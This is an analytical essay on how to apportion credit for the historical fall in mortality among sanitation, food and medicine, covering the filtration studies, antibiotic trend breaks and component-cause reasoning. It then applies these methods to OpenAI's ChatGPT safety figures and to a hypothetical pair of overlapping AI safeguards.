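Anderson, Charles and Rees (2018), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, used Cutler and Miller's data and code to reproduce their results. They then corrected the data and changed the disputed choices step by step to see which ones produced the large estimates.

Of the 410 infant death counts in the original data, 79 were wrong. Most of the errors came from nine cities between 1910 and 1917, when official tables listed deaths by race. Cutler and Miller meant to weight each race's death rate by its share of the population, but they applied the weights to the numbers of deaths. If 900 white and 200 non-white infants died in one year in a city that was 90 percent white, this method would give 830 deaths (0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 200) instead of 1,100. For Memphis and New Orleans it gave about half the true number. Other errors came from copying, such as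 771 infant deaths in Pittsburgh in 1904 instead of 1,771. An undercount limited to certain years can easily look like an improvement in health, and correcting the counts reduced the estimated effect on infant mortality from 37 log points to 13.

It had already fallen from 43 to 37 because of a smaller mistake. Memphis did not report its deaths to the Census Bureau in 1916. Cutler and Miller had entered this gap as a death rate of zero in the parts of the equation that refer to earlier years. Removing the affected observations also cut the estimate for total mortality from 16 to 13.

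Historical sources disagree about when some cities began to filter or chlorinate their water. Cutler and Miller telephoned waterworks to check, but doubted that some of the answers were precise. Philadelphia opened its first filter plant in 1902, but the plant that supplied most of its water was not complete until 1909. Anderson and colleagues used 1906 as the city's date. Cutler and Miller used 1908 and later came to prefer 1909. 1909 seems better, since the question is when most people's water changed.

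Baltimore began filtering its water on 13 September 1915. Cutler and Miller's method counts any year in which a city filtered its water as a full year of filtration, whereas Anderson and colleagues often counted only the months in which the plant was running. In their reply, *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”*, Cutler and Miller (2020) agree in principle that counting months is more accurate, but say that the ideal measure would also reflect how many people received clean water and how likely they were to die of water-borne disease. Nobody has that information. The choice affects little more than the first year of filtration in eight cities, but it changes the estimate for total mortality from 9 log points to 15.

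Calculating a death rate requires a population figure, but the census counted people only every ten years, so populations in between had to be estimated. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time, which assumed that cities were still growing as they had between 1900 and 1910. Anderson and colleagues instead drew a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. For Detroit in 1917, the Bureau's method implies a population of just over 600,000 and a death rate of 1,894 per 100,000, while the straight line gives a population of more than 800,000 and a death rate of 1,405. Because Cutler and Miller switched to the straight-line method for 1918, their figures show mortality in Detroit falling by 23 percent in the year of the influenza pandemic.

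*City trends.* Cutler and Miller allowed each city its own linear trend. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, a rejoinder with the same main title as their original paper, show that the estimated effect on total mortality falls from 13 log points to 6 without these trends. Cutler's 2018 paper with Catillon and Getzen also left them out and estimated an effect of 4 log points from data on the same cities. Omitting the trends is not clearly better, and Anderson and colleagues include them in their own model. But the estimate is not very secure, because removing the trends cuts it by more than half.

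The next table lists these changes. Except where noted, each figure is the estimated fall from filtration alone, in log points, and the other choices are Cutler and Miller's.

| Choice | Total mortality | Infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 16 | 43 |
| Treat Memphis's missing figures as missing | 16 → 13 | 43 → 37 |
| Correct the infant death counts | Does not apply | 37 → 13 |
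| Use Anderson and colleagues' dates, with part-years | 13 → 9 | 13 → 5 |
| Keep those dates but count part-years as whole years | 9 → 15 | 5 → 15 |
| Draw a straight line between censuses for population | 13 → 8 | Does not apply |
| Drop city-specific trends | 13 → 6 | Not reported |
| Anderson and colleagues' data and model, same 13 cities | 4 | 10 |
| Anderson and colleagues' data and model, 25 cities, 1900–1940 | 2 | About 12 |

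The effect of each choice depends on the others. Changing the population figures reduces the estimate by 5 log points in Cutler and Miller's model. When Anderson and colleagues made the same change after switching to their own model and allowing for other public health measures, it reduced the estimate by only half a log point.

### Twenty-five cities

The larger sample covers all 24 American cities with more than 150,000 people in 1900, plus Memphis. With it, Anderson and colleagues could also study sewage treatment, aqueducts and other clean-water projects, bacterial standards for milk, and rules that milk must come from cows tested for tuberculosis. The published version, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022), reports that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent and that none of the other measures seems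 to have contributed to the fall in mortality. The 2018 version found that filtration cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40 percent, a similar result to Cutler and Miller's.

An 11 or 12 percent reduction saved many children but explains little of the overall fall in infant mortality. In these cities, infant deaths fell from 383 per 100,000 residents in 1900 to 80 in 1940. Anderson and colleagues predict that they would have fallen to 97 if no city had built a filtration plant. Filtration therefore accounts for 17 of the fall of 303, or about 6 percent.

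Their negative findings are less certain. In their main model, chlorination appears to raise infant mortality by an implausible 8 to 10 percent. The result disappears under small changes to the model, but it suggests that other estimates of this size may be unreliable too. Averages can also hide an effect on one group. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* reports later work in which chlorination reduced infant mortality by 9 percent among Black Americans and had no observable effect among white Americans. The sewage study examined only treatment before disposal. The large cities already had sewers by the early 1900s or, like Baltimore, were about to build them, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of sewers themselves.

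### Cutler and Miller's reply

Cutler and Miller thanked their critics for finding the errors and accepted a much smaller effect on infants. They suggested that infants might not have been the group most sensitive to clean water, partly because of breastfeeding. Anderson and colleagues answered that many American mothers did not rely on breast milk alone and often gave babies a gruel of water and cow's milk. They also noted that other economists had cited the original 74 percent figure as evidence that clean water was perhaps the largest cause of the fall in infant mortality.

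Cutler and Miller conceded much less on total mortality. They tested whether the disputed dates mattered by using either their own dates or their critics' for each of the 13 cities, which gives 8,192 (2^13) combinations. Every combination produced an estimate within the 95 percent confidence interval around their own. But that interval runs from roughly 3 to 23 log points, so an estimate can fall within it and still imply that filtration did very little.

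In their published comment, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline*, Cutler and Miller (2022) conclude that filtration explains 38 percent of the fall in total mortality in their cities, close to the original 43 percent. Anderson and colleagues object that the 38 percent figure depends on an estimate of about 14 log points, which in turn depends on the Census Bureau's old population figures. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) concentrate on those population figures in their final reply, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline*.

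Anderson and colleagues have the stronger argument. The Bureau made its estimates without the results of the 1920 census, and some were badly wrong. It estimated Jersey City's population at more than 310,000 in 1917, but the 1920 census counted fewer than 300,000. Cutler and Miller are right that city populations did not grow evenly through a war and a pandemic, so a straight line between censuses is only an approximation. With the straight-line populations and Cutler and Miller's preferred choices for everything else, the estimate is 8 log points, or about a quarter of the fall in total mortality. Anderson and colleagues' own estimates are between 8 and 14 percent of that fall.

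### Deaths from diseases that water does not carry

If clean water caused 43 percent of the fall in total mortality, it must have prevented deaths from diseases that people do not catch from water. Cutler and Miller calculated that the reduction in typhoid explains only about 2 percent of the fall. They had no consistent records of diarrhoea deaths, so they assumed that water-borne diseases together killed about three times as many people as typhoid. That raises the share to 8 percent, which leaves 35 percentage points to be explained by other diseases.

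To explain them, Cutler and Miller turned to the Mills-Reincke phenomenon, named after Hiram Mills, a member of the Massachusetts board of health, and J. J. Reincke, a health officer in Hamburg. In the late nineteenth century, each had noticed that after a city began filtering its water, total deaths fell by more than the drop in water-borne disease could explain. The likely reason is that dirty water weakens people's resistance, so someone who survives typhoid or diarrhoea may later die of pneumonia. Cutler and Miller found that clean water also reduced deaths from pneumonia, meningitis, tuberculosis and diphtheria, and these reductions together made up another 24 percentage points.

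Part of this calculation is shaky. Anderson and colleagues did find usable records of diarrhoea deaths, and the ratio of these to typhoid deaths rose from 3.3 in 1900 to 11.3 in 1938. A more basic problem is that the Mills-Reincke effect depends on the size of the total effect. If filtration reduced total mortality by 2 log points instead of 16, there may be hardly any extra deaths to explain. Cutler and Miller's results by cause of death also came from the model and dates their critics dispute.

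The other main evidence comes from Chicago, where the death rate fell by 60 percent between 1850 and 1925. The city drew its water from Lake Michigan and let its sewage run into the same lake, so engineers dug tunnels to collect water farther from the shore and eventually reversed the flow of the Chicago River. Typhoid deaths dropped steeply after such projects, and so did deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis. The economists Joseph Ferrie and Werner Troesken attributed 35 to 56 percent of the fall in total mortality to cleaner water.

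Ferrie and Troesken used typhoid deaths to measure water quality, which is reasonable for a period when water was not regularly tested. But they studied only Chicago. Without another city for comparison, anything that reduced both typhoid and pneumonia there, such as less crowded housing, would look like an effect of clean water. Anderson and colleagues note that Chicago did not build a filtration plant until 1947. Ferrie and Troesken's estimate is therefore evidence about moving sewage away from drinking water, and perhaps about chlorination, but not about filtration.

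Even a small Mills-Reincke effect is a problem for McKeown's argument. He ruled out sanitation as a cause of the fall in airborne disease and credited the greater resistance of well-fed people, but people not weakened by diarrhoea may also be more likely to survive tuberculosis. The way a disease spreads explains how people catch it, but deaths can also fall because of anything that helps infected people recover.

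The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. People can catch tuberculosis from the milk of infected cows, and one estimate from 1939 put 12 percent of American infections down to the cattle form of the disease. "Water-borne" is an even looser label. Aidt and colleagues reproduce figures on how often outbreaks of different gut infections came from water:

| Infection | Share of outbreaks carried by water |
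|---|---|
| Cholera (the classical, most lethal type) | 83% |
| Typhoid | 74% |
| *Shigella sonnei*, a milder form of dysentery | 28% |
| *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea | 11% |
| Salmonella other than typhoid | 2% |

The infections that kill mainly babies and old people tend to spread from person to person, on food or by flies. By 1875, diarrhoea accounted for about 80 percent of the deaths in English towns that historians class as water-borne. Clean water could therefore have ended cholera but had little effect on most of the deaths classed as water-borne. American evidence supports this. Filtration reduced diarrhoea deaths among young children by 15 percent in the cooler months, but had little visible effect between June and September, when such deaths had traditionally been most common.

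### English towns

The English studies come closer to testing Szreter's claim, because they cover the decades in which councils began to spend heavily. They are also harder to carry out. An American filtration plant could change the water for much of a city within a few years, but English towns extended pipes and sewers to houses gradually, and few kept good records of who had them. Researchers have therefore used council spending as a substitute for those records.

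The economist Jonathan Chapman compared towns by their total outstanding debt and attributed up to 60 percent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900 to public investment. In a later paper, he found that cheaper borrowing after 1887 led towns to invest more in water and sewers, and that infant mortality fell as a result. Harris and Hinde found no obvious connection between mortality and the loans that towns sought or obtained for water and sanitation between 1851 and 1910. Death rates fell almost everywhere, including in country districts that spent little.

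Debt is a poor measure of sanitation because councils also borrowed for gasworks, trams and town halls, and because a town's debt shrinks as it repays a loan, although the sewer remains. Aidt and colleagues instead added up what towns spent on building waterworks and sewers. They also found weekly death counts for the towns themselves, whereas the districts in most earlier studies often included surrounding countryside. This limited them to the 16 largest towns outside London. Their main results cover only 11 of these, because private companies supplied the water in the other five throughout the period.

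They estimate that spending on sewers explains about 13 percent of the fall in total mortality between 1880 and 1909. Including the direct effect of water spending, which is uncertain, raises this to 17 percent. Sewers seem to have done more in towns that had also invested in water. The estimate is fairly fragile, because unmeasured differences between towns could account for all of it if they mattered about as much as the measured ones. They also found no clear effect on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, which is puzzling because sewers should have reduced those diseases most. With only 11 towns, though, they could easily have missed an effect.

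Spending on water can also be a misleading measure of improvement. In 1876 Birmingham bought a private waterworks at great cost, but the purchase did not immediately change anyone's water. The town later built a long pipeline from Wales because local wells could no longer supply its growing population. Without the pipeline the supply would probably have got worse, so the money may have saved lives without causing any fall in mortality. Aidt and colleagues also have longer records of water loans for Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford, where water investment could explain 39 percent of the fall in infant mortality between 1845 and 1884 but had almost no effect after 1875. Four towns are too few for much confidence in the exact figure.

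The English results conflict less than they appear to. Aidt and colleagues could reproduce Chapman's strong result for their towns only by including the 1860s, although debt records for that decade begin only in 1867. This may mean that the data for that decade are misleading, or that early investments did the most good. Harris and Hinde observe that mortality fell in both town and country, which is compatible with a modest effect of sewers, since Aidt and colleagues also leave more than four fifths of the later fall unexplained. But none of these studies shows that better food caused the rest. A panel comparison removes the effect of anything that improved everywhere at the same time, which could include diets, personal habits, weaker germs or public health measures that all towns adopted together.

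English and American researchers also agree that the best data may begin too late. Aidt and colleagues suspect that the first clean water supplies, before the 1880s, saved more lives than later improvements to them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that mortality in American cities was already well into its decline by 1900, when their studies begin. They have since collected death records for 14 cities from 1880 to 1899, and plan to study the years when those cities were building sewers.

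## The case for medicine: looking for a break when a treatment arrives

A good new drug can reach almost every city in a country within a few years, which leaves no untreated city for a panel comparison. Researchers who study medicine have therefore mostly compared periods instead of places. If a treatment saves lives, deaths from the disease should start to fall faster when doctors begin using it, a change statisticians call a trend break. McKeown and the McKinlays also argued from the dates of treatments, but they asked how much of the decline was still to come when a treatment arrived. Researchers who look for a trend break ask whether that remaining decline was faster than it would have been without the treatment.

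### Dutch deaths before and after antibiotics

Mackenbach found that deaths from infection in the Netherlands fell by 4 percent a year in 1921–1939 and by 10 percent a year in 1947–1968. The comparison leaves out the years disrupted by the Second World War. If a disease kills 100 people a year, a decline of 4 percent a year would reduce that to 66 after ten years, and a decline of 10 percent would reduce it to 35.

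| Cause of death | Change per year, 1921–1939 | Change per year, 1947–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | −6% | −16% |
| Scarlet fever | −3% | −13% |
| Puerperal fever (infection after childbirth) | −1% | −11% |
| Pneumonia | −4% | −5% |
| Measles | −8% | −9% |
| Typhoid | −10% | −2% |
| All infectious diseases | −4% | −10% |
| All other diseases | −1% | 0% |

The last row is a useful check because it shows that deaths in general did not start falling faster after the war. Measles is a second check, because antibiotics do not kill the virus that causes it, and its rate of decline hardly changed.

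Better living standards could also have sped up the decline, but Mackenbach found no sign in Dutch data that food and housing improved faster after the war. Public health programmes could explain the change only for tuberculosis. The Netherlands began pasteurising milk in 1940 and screening people with X-rays in 1949. But in the late 1940s and early 1950s, deaths from tuberculosis fell much faster than new cases did. Patients were apparently becoming more likely to survive, as would be expected from streptomycin, the first antibiotic against tuberculosis.

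The disappointing pneumonia figures may leave out much of what drugs did. The first sulfa drugs came into use in the second half of the 1930s, within Mackenbach's "before" period, and any sudden drop between 1940 and 1946 falls in the gap between his two periods. His earlier research with Caspar Looman found sudden drops in deaths from many infections when antibiotics arrived, and a faster decline afterwards.

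### From a faster decline to a share of the whole

Mackenbach then estimated how much of the total fall in Dutch mortality between the late 1870s and 1970 was directly caused by medical care. He used the McKinlays' calculation but multiplied each result by the fraction of the decline he was willing to credit to medicine.

| Group | Share of total fall | Part of its decline in these years | Part credited to medicine | Contribution to total fall |
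|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named infections after 1946 | 46% | 14% | 25–75% | 1.6–4.8% |
| Named infections, 1900–1946 | 46% | 57% | 5–20% | 1.3–5.2% |
| Infections hidden under other causes of death | 20–30% | As for named infections | As for named infections | 1.2–7.0% |
| Digestive diseases after 1930 | 3% | 23% | 30–70% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Deaths around birth after 1930 | 4% | 35% | 30–70% | 0.4–1.0% |
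| Total | | | | 4.7–18.5% |

The trend break helps only with the first row. If deaths from infection would have kept falling by 4 percent a year without antibiotics, antibiotics account for 6 points of the later 10 percent annual decline, or 60 percent of it. Their share would be larger if living standards had already had their full effect before the war, and smaller if the decline would have sped up anyway. Mackenbach allowed for both possibilities by using shares of 25 and 75 percent.

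The upper limit depends more on the next two rows. Mackenbach had no direct evidence for his estimate that medicine caused 5 to 20 percent of the decline in infections between 1900 and 1946. He assumed that sanatoria, contact tracing and similar measures had done some good. Counting hidden infections, such as those of feverish children whose deaths doctors recorded as convulsions, then raises the estimate for all infections by 40 to 70 percent. With that increase included, medicine before 1946 accounts for almost 9 of the 18.5 percentage points.

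Antibiotics could account for at most 6.4 percent of the fall in mortality, and that assumes they caused the entire decline in named infections after 1946. The McKinlays' estimate of 3.5 percent for the United States is a little below Mackenbach's lower limit, so the two studies differ less on antibiotics than on older treatments and vague death certificates.

A treatment can also work well and still account for only a small share of a century's decline in mortality. Mackenbach quotes A. F. Lever, who pointed out in *The Lancet* in 1977 that English archers did better at Agincourt than English riflemen did on the Somme. That doesn't make bows better weapons than rifles. Antibiotics arrived when mortality was already low, so they had fewer deaths left to prevent than sanitation and better food did.

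Medicine looks much more important if the analysis starts later. Mackenbach calculated how much Dutch life expectancy rose between the early 1950s and the early 1980s because fewer people died of conditions that doctors had learned to treat or prevent. Women gained 3.95 years this way, about two thirds of their total gain of 5.86 years. Men gained 2.96 years, but their life expectancy rose by only 1.91 years because more of them were dying of other conditions. Medicine's share of the improvement for men could therefore exceed 100 percent. Mackenbach says that crediting medical care with the whole decline in these conditions would be too generous, though care also reduced deaths from some diseases he left out, such as heart disease.

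### Sulfa drugs in the United States

A more convincing test compares deaths from diseases a new treatment can treat with deaths from diseases it cannot, around the time the treatment arrived. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith did this for sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for several infections, in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (2010). They studied American deaths around 1937, when the drugs came into wide use.

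This works like a panel comparison, but the comparison group is diseases that sulfa drugs do not cure, such as tuberculosis, instead of cities that had not yet acted. It removes the effect of anything that improved survival equally across all the diseases.

Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that between 1937 and 1943 sulfa drugs reduced pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent, maternal deaths by 24 to 36 percent and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent. This is probably the best evidence that medicine saved many lives before penicillin. But the estimates depend on the comparison with other diseases. For example, if maternity wards had become cleaner in the same years, maternal deaths would have fallen faster than tuberculosis deaths even without the drugs.

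The McKinlays had looked at pneumonia in the same country and described a smooth decline that treatment did not affect. But they fitted their curves to only nine or ten death rates from 1900 to 1973, or about one every eight years, so they could easily have missed a drop between 1937 and 1943. They also fitted a single curve to the years before and after treatment, so the drugs could have helped shape the trend from which the McKinlays were looking for a departure. The McKinlays admitted that such a crude fit might miss a change, but replied that death rates were by then so low that only a very marked change would show in overall mortality.

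That reply concerns the drugs' share of the century's decline, and the two studies are compatible on that. By the McKinlays' figures, pneumonia mortality fell by about 1.42 per 1,000 between 1900 and 1973. If the rate was 0.4 per 1,000 when sulfa drugs arrived, a 25 percent reduction would be 0.1 per 1,000. The drugs would have saved one in four people who would otherwise have died of pneumonia, but accounted for only 7 percent of the long fall in pneumonia deaths and less than 1 percent of the fall in total mortality.

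The findings on scarlet fever do conflict. The McKinlays dated its treatment from penicillin in 1946, when the death rate was already negligible. If sulfa drugs had by then cut deaths by more than half, the McKinlays counted that medical success as part of the decline before treatment. They also left out deaths in childbirth, which were not among the ten diseases they studied.

### Income, knowledge and what remains

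The demographer Samuel Preston made a broader case for medical knowledge in 1975. He plotted the life expectancy of many countries against their income per head in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in each period, but the curve moved upwards over time, so life expectancy at a given income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s.

Preston used this to separate the effect of income from other factors. Imagine a country where life expectancy rose from 50 to 62 while income doubled. If countries with the higher income already had a life expectancy of 53 in the 1930s, income explains 3 of the 12 years and the upward movement of the curve explains 9. Preston estimated that rising income accounted for 10 to 25 percent of the worldwide gain between the 1930s and the 1960s. He credited most of the rest to advances in health knowledge and technology, such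 as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, which poor countries could import.

Like McKeown, Preston credited one cause with most of what he could not otherwise explain. Anything that lengthens life at a given income can move the curve, including better schools or a fairer distribution of food. *Mortality and development revisited* recounts that Preston tested two of these possibilities in 1980 by adding literacy and nutrition to the calculation, using 36 countries around 1940 and 120 around 1970. In poorer countries, life expectancy had still risen by 8.8 years more than income, literacy and nutrition could explain. Food is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but the result does not identify which technology was responsible.

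Timing gives some independent support. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022), which covers about 150 years, also finds that the curve moved upwards. Life expectancy kept rising between 1920 and 1970, although average incomes stagnated or fell across countries for part of that time. The study concludes that advances in medical knowledge played a significant role, alongside economic growth and public provision of health care. This evidence has little bearing on Victorian England, where mortality fell before most of these medical technologies existed.

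Preston's "knowledge" also includes things that other researchers would call sanitation. A city that filters its water because scientists found that germs cause typhoid is using medical knowledge, but Cutler and Miller would count the lives saved as a benefit of clean water. Mackenbach similarly credits medicine indirectly with a small part of what sanitation achieved. Many sanitary reformers in the Netherlands and elsewhere in western Europe were doctors, who used what they had learned from patients to study disease and propose reforms. After 1900, doctors also helped to spread advice on hygiene through clinics for infants and toddlers. Mackenbach notes, however, that sanitary reforms needed engineers just as much.

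The McKinlays distinguished knowing what causes a disease from being able to treat it, since doctors have sometimes had one without the other. They measured only the effects of treatments and vaccines, which is reasonable for deciding whether to pay for more drugs. Someone deciding whether to fund medical research should also count indirect benefits, such as sanitation improved by medical knowledge, but adding medicine's share to sanitation's would then count some lives twice.

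### What a trend break requires

Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, set out the usual equation for a trend break in one series:

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *cP* + *ds* + error

Here *Y* is the outcome, such as monthly deaths, and *t* is time. *P* is 0 before the measure starts and 1 afterwards, and *s* is the time since it started. The number *b* is the old trend, *c* is the sudden jump and *d* is the change in the trend. Together, *c* and *d* give the measure's effect only if the old trend would have continued without it. The McKinlays rejected this kind of projection.

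The method needs a treatment that arrives on a clear date and spreads quickly. Suppose a drug prevents 30 percent of deaths but takes ten years to reach every patient. Deaths then fall by an extra 3 percent or so of their original level each year, which is hard to detect if they normally vary by 5 percent from year to year. The trend before the drug must also be stable and long enough to measure. And nothing else that affects deaths can change at the same time, because the estimate of the drug's effect would include that change too.

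Baicker and Svoronos tested the trend-break method on an experiment in Oregon, where a lottery begun in 2008 gave some people access to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Those who gained insurance went to hospital emergency departments substantially more often than people who lost the lottery. But when Baicker and Svoronos applied the trend-break method to the winners alone, it showed a large fall in visits, and the standard corrections did not fix the error.

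The method sometimes performs better. Baicker and Svoronos also describe research by Fretheim and colleagues, who checked the method against randomised trials of nine changes in health care, such as computer alerts for doctors. The results agreed in eight cases, and adding a comparison group made them agree in the ninth. But Fretheim and colleagues counted two results as agreeing if their margins of error overlapped, which can easily happen when estimates are imprecise.

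### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

OpenAI made a claim of this kind in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that recent work reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards. Estimated from real conversations, the reduction was 65 percent for both possible psychosis or mania and suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October.

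The update had a clear start date, and a new default model reaches most users quickly. But the company published only one percentage fall for each subject, not weekly rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether undesired replies were already becoming rarer before it. Several other things changed around the same time. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced some of them on 2 September, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the head of ChatGPT on another.

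| Change | Date | How it could affect the rate of undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| New default model | 3 October | It writes most of the replies |
| Moving sensitive messages to other models | In testing by 28 September | A different model writes the reply |
| Parental controls, with stricter default behaviour for linked teenagers' accounts | Promised on 2 September for the following month | Changes replies to some teenagers |
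| Wider access to crisis hotlines | Announced by 27 October | May add help that a reply would otherwise lack |
| Reminders to take breaks | In place by 2 September | May shorten long conversations |

For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65 percent fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. The other two figures refer to the model update, but routing could affect them even if the company counted only the default model's replies, because moving the most distressed users to another model would leave the default model with easier conversations.

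Tests before release can separate the model's effect from those of these other changes, because testers can give the same conversations to both versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies that did not break the company's rules rose from 27.3 percent for the August model to 92.6 percent for the October one on mental health, and from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on emotional reliance. These gains are probably larger than is typical, since the company built the tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly. A new model will usually score higher on such cases even if it is not much better overall.

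The addendum also covers subjects that the company had not announced as targets of the update, which makes a rough comparison possible, like the untreatable diseases in the sulfa study:

| Subject | Failures, August model | Failures, October model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
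| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% | 58% |
| Non-violent crime | 28.0% | 20.0% | 29% |
| Harassment and threats | 34.7% | 29.4% | 15% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | 12% increase |

Failures fell in eight of the nine other subjects, typically by about a quarter, so the new model seems to have been somewhat safer in general. Failures on mental health and emotional reliance fell by far more, so the work on those subjects very likely made a difference. The case is weaker for self-harm, because failures on sexual exploitation fell by more than those on self-harm without any announced effort.

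Clinicians found smaller improvements, judging that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations. The clinicians may have been stricter than the automatic graders, or the August model may have been worse than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of ratings, so what counts as an undesired reply is uncertain. The company also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. Its figures measure how well replies matched those guides, not whether fewer users came to harm.

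Newer figures do not extend the same series. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in those about harming others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harming others. All four figures come from internal tests of difficult cases. They also measure a rise in safe replies instead of a fall in undesired ones. A rise in safe replies from 40 to 60 percent, for example, would be a 50 percent improvement, but undesired replies would have fallen by only a third.

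The 2026 update again combined several changes, including new training and "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The company compared replies with and without the summaries in ordinary chats and found users had no meaningful preference. The same comparison in high-risk conversations would show how much the summaries add to the new training.

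## The case that credit cannot be divided

Researchers who dispute a figure such as Cutler and Miller's 43 percent for clean water usually propose another. A more radical objection is that there may be no correct percentage, because the causes worked together. If a hungry child with diarrhoea died of pneumonia in 1890, better food, cleaner water and an antibiotic might each have saved the child. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the death was due to the lack of each.

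The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point in 1974 with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no count can show how much of the wall each man built.

### Sufficient and component causes

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman developed a model of how causes work together. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease and includes nothing unnecessary. Each condition in the set is a component cause. In one of the paper's examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail are all component causes. If any one of them had been removed,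 the hip would not have broken. Other people break their hips in other ways, so a handrail on that path would prevent only some broken hips.

Rothman and Greenland use invented figures for head and neck cancer to show that the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking is responsible for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had not drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol is responsible for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent. Both shares are correct, and they add up to 142 percent because each includes the cancers that needed both smoking and alcohol.

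Pearce and Greenland (2022) count such cases in another invented example. Of 35 cases of disease, 21 needed both smoking and asbestos, 9 needed only smoking and 4 needed only asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86 percent), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71 percent, misprinted as 61 in the paper). These percentages add up to 157. With more causes the total can be higher, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that it has no upper limit.

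People who argue about shares often forget that a single case can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancers, so work could not have caused that many. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because one person's cancer can be due to both asbestos and cigarettes. McKeown made a similar mistake when he attributed the fall in deaths from each group of diseases mainly to one cause. Someone's survival of tuberculosis could be due to both nutrition and sanitation.

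A cause can also look strong in one place and weak in another although it works the same way in both. Some strains of chicken develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, only one of them susceptible, will think the condition genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, will blame the diet. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that nobody can divide the credit for a single case between genes and environment, but points out that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a whole population. That is true on each of these farms, but the factor is genes on the first and diet on the second, so the answer from one farm is wrong on the other.

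### Two safeguards and one hundred harms

In Rothman's terms, a safeguard prevents harm by removing a component cause. A request leads to harm only if someone intends harm, the model can help and every safeguard in the way fails. Either of two safeguards may therefore be enough to prevent the same harm.

Suppose that people would cause 100 serious harms a year with an AI model that had no safeguards. With safeguard A alone they would cause 40, with safeguard B alone 50, and with both 20. Added on its own, A prevents 60 harms and B prevents 50. Those numbers add up to 110, but the two safeguards together prevent only 80.

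The removal effects instead add up to too little. Removing A from the pair raises the number of harms from 20 to 50, an increase of 30, and removing B raises it from 20 to 40, an increase of 20. The sum is 50, so 30 of the 80 prevented harms are credited to neither safeguard.

Assume that together the two safeguards stop every harm that either would stop alone. Then A stops 30 harms that B would miss, B stops 20 that A would miss, and either would stop another 30. The sum of the addition effects includes the last 30 harms twice, and the sum of the removal effects leaves them out.

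The company's own records would not show how to divide the credit, because the drop recorded for each safeguard would depend on which one came first. If the company had introduced A first, the yearly count would have fallen by 60, and then by 20 when it added B. If it had introduced B first, the count would have fallen by 50, and then by 30 when it added A. The total reduction is 80 either way, but A would get 75 percent of the credit in the first case and 38 percent in the second.

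All this happens even though A and B do not affect each other's performance. B stops half of the harms it faces, whether those are the original 100 or the 40 that get past A. Whether the two safeguards interact therefore depends on the scale we choose. There is no interaction in log points, because A reduces harm by 92 log points and B by 69 in either order, but there is one in the number of harms, because each safeguard prevents fewer when the other is present.

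The choice of scale also matters in real research. By Cutler and Miller's original estimate, clean water accounts for 59 percent of the fall in infant mortality if we count it as the first cause to act, but about 35 percent if we count it as the last. The economists Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, divide log points by log points and get 47 percent.

Now suppose that 35 harms a year get past both safeguards instead of 20. Each safeguard alone would stop as many harms as before, but the two tend to miss the same requests, as two classifiers trained on the same examples might. B alone would still stop half of the original 100 harms, but it stops only 5 of the 40 that get past A.

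| | 20 harms with both | 35 harms with both |
|---|---|---|
| Total prevented | 80 | 65 |
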